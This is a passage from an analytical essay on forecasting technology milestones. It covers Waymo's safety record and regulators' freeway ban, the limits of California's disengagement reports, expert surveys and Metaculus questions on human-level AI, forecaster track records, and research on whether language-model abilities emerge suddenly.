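Waymo did this analysis itself, although it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and made the data public. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. Waymo partly addresses this with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. The crash comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, and Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

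The IIHS study is better evidence because Waymo did not run it. The researchers counted only the crashes in reports from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes people would have reported, and the overall figure is based on only 64 driverless crashes. Still, their injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's.

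All of this evidence comes from cars already running without drivers. Forecasters in the 2010s had to work with demonstrations and test records.

### From a demonstration to an empty driver's seat

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in a Waymo car around Palo Alto in about 2014. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the car drove perfectly and that he had thought the technology "was very close". The public launch in Phoenix came about six years after that ride.

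A short demonstration ride is weak evidence that a driverless car is safe. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 miles on average, its chance of finishing a ten-mile ride without one is e^(−10/100), or about 90%. A car that averages one every million miles is almost certain to finish without one, so a perfect ride is only about 1.1 times as likely in the safer car. But if both worked as taxis covering 200 miles a day, the first would average two dangerous mistakes a day and the second about one every 14 years.

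It takes a great many miles to tell the two apart. If a car fails p times per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is about e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

as the failure-free distance needed for 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p. For one failure per million miles, that is three million miles. A single test car driving 100 miles a day would need 82 years, while Waymo's 2026 fleet covers that distance in less than a week. Deaths are so rare that they require far more driving. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work with a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which by this formula takes about 275 million miles without a single death. Waymo's total approached that distance only in mid-2026, and it combines many versions of the software.

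Between the demonstration and the service, the car's failure rate also has to fall by a factor of 10,000, from one failure per 100 miles to one per million. If the rate halves every year, this takes log2(10,000), or about 13 years. If it falls tenfold every year, it takes four years. Demonstrations would hardly help a forecaster tell which is happening. After one year, the car that improves more slowly would complete a ten-mile ride without a failure 95% of the time, and the car that improves faster would do so 99% of the time.

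Karpathy calls this process a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and in his experience each further nine takes about the same amount of work. In the example, the car goes from two nines per mile to six. Karpathy guesses that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, and at that pace the remaining four would take seven to ten years. His guess is a loose recollection, and assuming constant work per nine may even be optimistic, because each nine makes failures ten times rarer and engineers then need ten times as much driving to find as many failures. A small test fleet can't make up for this, though a growing fleet or good simulation can.

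Karpathy won't consider self-driving finished until people no longer need to get a driver's license. He suspects that remote staff do more for Waymo's cars than passengers realize, though he says he doesn't know the specifics. He also expects Tesla's approach to spread more easily than Waymo's, which relies on more sensors. His years at Tesla may have influenced that view.

### Whether test records could predict the date

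California published the data that forecasters would most obviously extrapolate. Since 2014, the state has required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report *disengagements*, the occasions when a safety driver took over because of a technology failure or some other concern. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles in 2018, half the previous year's rate.

A forecaster in early 2019 could have extended that trend until disengagements were as rare as human crashes. Human drivers have about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 300,000 miles. Going from one disengagement every 11,017 miles to one every 300,000 takes 4.8 doublings, which at one doubling a year would take until about 2023. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the lowest rate of any manufacturer in 2019 as 76 disengagements per million miles, or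 one every 13,000 miles, so Waymo improved by at most about 19% that year. At 19% a year, the predicted date moves to about 2037. Waymo opened to the public in 2020, before either date.

Nobody seems to have published a forecast like this, so the disengagement trend has no real record of predicting arrival dates. The closest is a remark in *Safety Case Templates* suggesting that a required disengagement rate in proportion to the human crash rate would, on the face of it, be feasible "if not now, then in the near future". The paper then lists reasons to distrust the data.

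An earlier paper by Zhao's team, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), did make forecasts from the reports, but only of how far Waymo's cars would go before the next disengagement. The team fitted eight statistical models to 51 months of data containing 528 disengagements, and compared the predictions made after each disengagement with the distance the cars then drove. Most of the models consistently overestimated or consistently underestimated the distance. Correcting them for their past errors removed much of this bias, and most then estimated 7,000 to 8,000 miles. The team considered such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car was safe.

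*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reanalysed the reports from December 2017 to November 2019 and found no clear improvement for Waymo. Its best estimate is that disengagements per mile fell by about 2% a month, but the yearly change could have been anything from a fall of nearly half to a rise of about 13%. Less than a year after this period ended, Waymo was taking members of the public around Phoenix with nobody at the wheel.

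The reports didn't show this partly because they cover only public roads in California, and Phoenix is in Arizona. They also leave out simulation and private tracks. Waymo could choose where to start, and its cars could be ready for the easiest place long before they were ready for the places where it was still testing.

Disengagements also depend on the safety driver. Companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, according to Robohub (2019), so many disengagements would never have led to a crash. In other cases the car does something dangerous and neither the car nor the driver detects it. As drivers come to trust a car they may intervene less, and the disengagement rate then falls even if the software hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues add that a company judged by this rate has a reason to lower the rate instead of improving safety. They also warn that a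 new software version can be worse than the last, and that a forecast based on the old trend won't reflect this until the car starts failing.

Comparing companies is no easier. The California Department of Motor Vehicles says in a press release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One company may test on busy city streets and another on quiet suburban ones. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that data that regulators collect for monitoring can be accurate and still not measure the ability people want to compare.

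The measure also stops being available when it matters most to a forecaster, because a driverless car has no safety driver to take over and California doesn't require disengagement reports for commercial service. In April 2026 the state adopted new rules for tracking system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking instead. The proposed definition of hard braking was a drop in speed of at least 3 meters per second, at a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. This measure doesn't depend on a safety driver's judgment, but a company could still improve its figure by choosing easier roads.

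### Money

The industry had spent about $100 billion by October 2022, according to Chafkin's Bloomberg article *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (2022). Yearly investment peaked in 2021 and then fell.

No evidence shows that milestone promises caused this spending. Testing that would require comparing companies that promised dates with similar companies that didn't, or looking at what investors did just after a promise. The timing is inconclusive. Many promises came in 2015 to 2017, before spending peaked, which is consistent with the promises attracting the money. But several of the promised dates had passed by 2021, and missed deadlines would not normally encourage record investment. Interest rates were also close to zero in 2021, investors were putting record sums into start-ups of all kinds, and Waymo had just shown in Phoenix that a driverless service was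 possible. The investment may also have led to the promises, since a company that has raised billions has to tell its investors when to expect a return.

Missed dates were also a poor guide to when to leave. Waymo's rides grew 25-fold in the two and a half years after Chafkin's article. But Karpathy believed in late 2025 that the service was still uneconomical, which was one reason he gave for Waymo's small fleet.

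### Permission by stages

Companies also needed permission, which California grants in stages. Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. It has to drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. By the formula above, 50,000 miles without a failure shows only that failures are rarer than one per 17,000 miles, which is far short of human performance. The mileage requirement can therefore only screen out bad systems. The company also has to submit a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

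Permits also cover specific areas. In November 2025 the DMV expanded Waymo's permitted territory, which had been mainly the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may charge passengers. It approved one Waymo filing in August 2026, more than six months after the company submitted it (CPUC, 2026). A forecast of when a service will open in a particular city therefore has to allow for two regulators as well as the technology.

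Regulators can take permission away in the same small steps. The 2026 rules let the DMV limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they may drive. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in late 2025 and later added Miami and Austin. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars had trouble with construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars drove into closed work zones. It resumed the rides later that year. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

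On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order covers both driverless testing and the commercial service (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide but continued its service on other streets. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, which put it back at the first stage of the permit process for those roads.

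Nobody could have predicted this from Waymo's crash statistics, which exclude freeways. Even if they had included freeways, the Route 101 incident would have added nothing to the total, because Waymo says there was no collision and nobody was hurt. The DMV responded to a recurring kind of mistake before it led to a serious crash. To get its permission back, Waymo has to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable, and the word "reliably" does not specify how many miles without a mistake would be enough.

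The ban also complicates any forecast of when driverless freeway rides would arrive. A prediction that they would reach Los Angeles by the end of 2025 was correct, but passengers couldn't book one there in late November 2026.

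## Surveys and forecasting questions about human-level AI

SAE International gave forecasters of driverless cars a shared standard. Nobody has written one for AI that can do everything people can, so anyone who surveys experts about it has to define it first. The definition can shift the forecast by decades, and in the best-known surveys the shift is in an illogical direction.

### Every task or every occupation

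Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, which had 352 respondents, or 21% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger one from October 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had all recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Only 15% of those contacted replied, but the team looked for signs that people with unusual opinions were more likely to answer and found no large bias.

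The team asked each respondent about one of two milestones, assigned at random. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

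An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. For any year t,

P(full automation by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The respondents put them the other way round in all three surveys with published results. These are the years by which the combined forecast gave each milestone a 50% chance:

| Survey | HLMI (every task) | Full automation (every occupation) | Gap |
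|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the gap can't come from pessimists having chosen the second one. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, but the questions differed in more than the definition. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult jobs such as surgery may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only if the question mentioned occupations, or have taken "automation" to mean that employers had actually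 replaced their staff. An experiment that changed one of these features at a time could separate the explanations.

The gap is much smaller for the dates given a 10% chance. In 2023 the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. A government deciding how soon to prepare would care more about those ten years than about the 69 years between the dates given a 50% chance.

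A 2019 survey used an easier definition. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machines only had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That should happen sooner than beating everyone at everything, yet *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the median answer as 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The comparison is rough because different people answered. Still, lowering the requirement seems to have made little difference, while replacing "tasks" with "occupations" and adding a few examples made a huge one. Respondents may react more to what a question brings to mind than to its exact terms.

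### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues kept the definition the same in a second test. They asked half of the respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. They then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

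People who supplied years reached a 50% chance of human-level AI after 17 years, or around 2040, while people who supplied probabilities reached it after 34 years, or around 2057. The earlier surveys had the same pattern. The published date of 2047 weights the two groups equally because nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The expected wait fell by a little over a third in both cases, from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for full automation. A single increase in the expected speed of progress would produce both shifts, since a faster rate shortens every wait by the same proportion.

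Researchers changed their minds less about narrower abilities than about human-level AI. For the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them the dates moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so a one-year change is a larger share of the wait than it would be for a distant milestone. Even so, the respondents had apparently learned more about human-level AI than about the steps toward it.

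No results from a newer survey in the series have been published. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that a fourth survey had taken place in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". The AI Impacts blog still did not list them in May 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is the closest thing to an update. It reports answers that the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave in April and May 2026. LEAP uses a different definition, counting a commercial system as AGI if it outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. This is an easier standard than HLMI, partly because it excludes physical work and allows the machines to be more expensive. The median expert still said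 2050, three years later than researchers in 2023 had said for HLMI. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

Those LEAP dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Taken at face value, the experts' answers give a chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to be 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. That puts the unconditional date in the late 2050s. (The calculation is approximate, because it combines medians that may come from different people.)

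Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes an AI Digest survey that used Grace's wording for HLMI. Half of its 421 forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date. Most had found the survey through social media and a newsletter, and they tended to be early in their careers and worried about AI. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the last of nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Whoever scores it will have to decide what it meant, at a time when some people already say that AGI exists.

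### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus took the opposite approach and wrote practical tests into its questions. It asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarizes what a weakly general system has to do:

- Hold a text conversation convincing enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots based on the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person.
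- Score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, multiple-choice questions that take some knowledge of the world.
- Do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages.
- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

One system has to do all four, so a developer can't meet the requirements by combining a chess program, a chatbot and a game player. The requirements for a general system are harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question from another forecasting site, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio and the judges try to expose it as a machine. The system also has to assemble a model car, answer questions in many subjects and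 write code.

Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a median date, which has moved both ways:

| Question | Earlier medians | Median on October 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | October 18, 2025 (before that date); June 23, 2028 (June 2026) | September 3, 2027 |
| General | September 2032 (March 2026) | November 8, 2030 |

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records the earliest figure, and a copy kept by Longterm Wiki records the March figure. The first date forecast for a weakly general system passed, and by June 2026 the median had moved more than two and a half years later. Over the next four months, it moved about ten months earlier. The date for a general system moved 22 months earlier between March and October.

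Both questions were still unresolved when Metaculus listed them on October 26, 2026. The range beside the median for the weakly general AI question began on September 23, 2026, about a month earlier. Some users either hadn't updated their predictions or thought that a system could already pass but nobody had demonstrated it.

People disagree about how much remains. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February the business professor Ethan Mollick considered every test passed except the Atari game: the Winograd questions by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the conversation by GPT-4.5. But Metaculus requires a single model to pass all four tests. A newer model could presumably pass the first three, so the main obstacle may be that companies have little reason to prove that their models can finish the Atari game.

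Forecasters also misjudged which test AI would pass last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the conversation test was the hardest because it was the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. By Mollick's count, AI passed it before the video game test, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The criteria are exact enough to settle a bet, but the question's resolution date may now reflect interest in *Montezuma's Revenge* more than AI's capabilities. A reader who sees only the headline "weakly general AI in 2027" would not know this.

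### How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI yet, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that experts therefore have no track record on that question. They do have a track record on nearer-term questions, and the best evidence of it comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

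The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four concerned what AI could do. Three of these were about scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The fourth was about winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

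| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred. They were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the median of all forecasts was not clearly better than the rule. This is limited evidence in favor of trends, since the rule did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that, unlike AI scores, changed slowly.

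Forecasters underestimated the one-off event, the gold medal, more than the benchmark scores. Superforecasters gave the three benchmark scores an average probability of 12% and the gold medal 2.3%, while experts gave them 30% and 8.6%. But one medal is very little evidence, and it may have been harder to predict however the question was posed. A gold medal depends on reaching a certain points total, so the organizers could have asked how many points an AI would score.

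The AI Digest survey allows a closer comparison, because the same people predicted benchmark scores and yes-or-no events for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
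| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench was off by much more than ten points. The yes-or-no questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

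A common way to grade such answers is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The three forecasts score 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. On this evidence, the forecasters knew a good deal about benchmark scores and almost nothing about OpenAI's ratings. Three questions are too few to say that yes-or-no events are harder to forecast in general, and these three depended on the company's decisions as well as its models.

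It is also easier to look accurate when predicting a score. The median forecast for the best Cybench score was 62% and the actual score was 82%, so the forecast was 20 points too low but still partly right. If the survey had asked only whether the score would pass 60%, the same forecast would have implied "probably yes", which was right. If it had asked about 80%, the forecast would have implied "probably no", which was wrong. Whether the forecasters looked accurate would have depended on the cut-off the organizers chose, even though the forecasters' beliefs were the same.

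Forecasts of quantities can still be inaccurate. The forecasters expected the leading AI companies' combined yearly revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. LEAP's panel also did badly in spring 2026, when it predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

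Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that across many such forecasts, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most. Experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Executives who predicted driverless cars were too optimistic by far more, so a forecaster can't correct the industry's dates by adding a standard delay.

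### Different readings or real uncertainty

Much of the disagreement about human-level AI may come from people reading the same words differently. Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project analyzed the AI Digest survey together, yet they describe its HLMI threshold differently. Epoch AI takes HLMI to mean every task, seemingly including robotics, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as every *cognitive* task. If the analysts read the term differently, many of the 421 respondents probably did too.

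LEAP had similar trouble with a question that offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that even this scenario was close to AGI. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that some people, looking at the same AI systems and the same description, thought the slow scenario had already come true.

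Another way to deal with vague wording is to appoint a judge. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. LEAP's AGI question depends on whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. A judge can handle cases that the definition's author didn't foresee, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's opinion as well as the technology.

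This can also confuse the people who report the results. LEAP asked what percentage of its panel would choose each of the three scenarios in 2030. The average expert said 23% would choose the rapid one, and *Introducing LEAP* presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But forecasters who expected 23% of the panel to choose it would give the same answer whether they were certain or only guessing. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report in December 2025, and its later AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

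Clearer definitions would remove some of the disagreement, probably including a large part of the 69-year gap between forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations". They wouldn't remove the 17-year difference between people who gave years and people who gave probabilities, because both groups read the same definition of HLMI. Many researchers seem to work out a forecast only when asked. Forecasts also remain uncertain when the tests are exact. Metaculus's question about a general system specifies tests involving a two-hour conversation and a model car, and its forecast range still ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

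A single date hides this uncertainty. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 seems distant, but the same researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI within four years. Results on near-term questions have not narrowed the range much. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. According to Epoch AI, some people with long timelines also expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that high scores mean human-level AI is near.

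Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, proposed a more concrete milestone in early 2026: a population of AI systems that could keep itself running and growing if every human died. These systems would need robots to maintain power stations, mine materials and make chips. The newsletter predicts that this milestone will more likely than not be reached within ten years, and that many people who say AGI already exists would find that forecast crazy. The milestone could therefore reveal disagreements between people who use "AGI" loosely. But the newsletter also predicts a period when AI does most of this work and nobody is sure whether it could replace the few humans still involved.

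## Whether capabilities appear suddenly

If AI models gain abilities suddenly, it makes sense to forecast when each ability will arrive, because the trend in earlier scores won't show that it is about to appear. If abilities grow gradually, forecasters can anticipate them from that trend, and the threshold for saying an ability has arrived is partly a matter of choice. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether abilities appear suddenly, focusing mostly on language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting text.

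*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It measures size mainly by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On its graphs, scores stay close to random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply. In a test of simple arithmetic, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero below about 2 × 10^22 operations, and Google's LaMDA models did so below about 10^23.

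Even people who built the models have misread a flat line of this kind. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the problem and suggested trying another. Google later used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, and it scored above chance.

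The size at which an ability appeared also varied between families of models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data. So even if a jump is real, the size at which it happens in one family is a poor predictor of the size at which it will happen in the next.

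### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these jumps come mainly from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has L symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the model's expected score is p^L. For ten symbols, this gives:

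| Accuracy per symbol | Average number of wrong symbols | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

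Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Marking each answer as entirely right or wrong made the ability seem to appear suddenly, but counting the wrong symbols in the same answers showed steady improvement with model size. Asking many more questions also showed that even the smallest model sometimes got a whole answer right.

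The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only for choosing the right option. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability a model puts on the right option. That result is stronger evidence than the 92% figure, which proves little by itself because many of the tests may use those two rules anyway.

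Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models gave the right answer a steadily higher probability as they grew larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers could not tell from this how large a model had to be before its score would rise.

### Whether the whole answer matters

For many purposes, only a perfect answer is useful. A company that used a model to copy ten-digit account numbers would have to throw away nearly all of the results if the model's accuracy was 50% per digit, but could use 90% of them if it was 99%. The model's usefulness could therefore rise suddenly even if its skill grew gradually. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for mastery of the task. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem,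 Bailey and colleagues, 2026) states that a substitute metric that changes gradually, such as the probability of the right answer, "is not the metric of interest".

A forecaster could still use the gradual measure to predict the sudden one. To get half of its ten-symbol answers right, a model needs a per-symbol accuracy of 0.5^(1/10), or about 93%. For hundred-symbol answers, it needs about 99.3%. If per-symbol accuracy follows a trend, the forecaster can estimate when models will reach each level. But the real curve may differ a lot from p^L, because mistakes are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that writes software can find and fix some of its own errors.

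Some jumps remain even when researchers use gradual measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models at intermediate points in training and compared the results with the *training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On two exam-style benchmarks, performance began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level, whether they measured it by the number of right answers, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score.

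Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found abrupt changes inside small models. They studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size, each from a different random starting point. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability a model gave to the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between consecutive saved copies of the model. The timing varied randomly from run to run, but larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned it.

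When the jump happened, several of the model's *attention heads*, the parts that control which earlier words it draws on, had just settled into useful patterns. When Baherwani and colleagues copied those patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

The scoring rule can't explain this result, because the probability of the right answer is a gradual measure. But these models are tiny by current standards, and each task is only to predict the next word or number. A broad ability such as writing software probably depends on many small skills. If a model learned each skill suddenly, but at its own random moment, its overall performance could still improve steadily.

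### Predicting a jump from smaller models

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They can predict its training loss quite well, and the loss is a reasonable guide to ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities whatever their size, as long as they learned from the same mix of text. However, loss isn't always a reliable way to predict a particular ability, and models with lower loss sometimes perform worse.

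*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed the loss smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. Performance jumped suddenly on some of the other 28, but on the rest it got worse as the loss fell, was noisy, or had no trend. The same task could also follow a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options.

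Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the probability a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could write, was strongly correlated with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the right answer was compared only with the other listed options, and marking answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

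Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% gets the question right if the others have 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrong if one of them has 40%. Forecasters therefore have to predict how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong options. In the 2023 paper, LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, but the 2024 paper found that using the Brier score did not make scores predictable, because it depends on the wrong options too.

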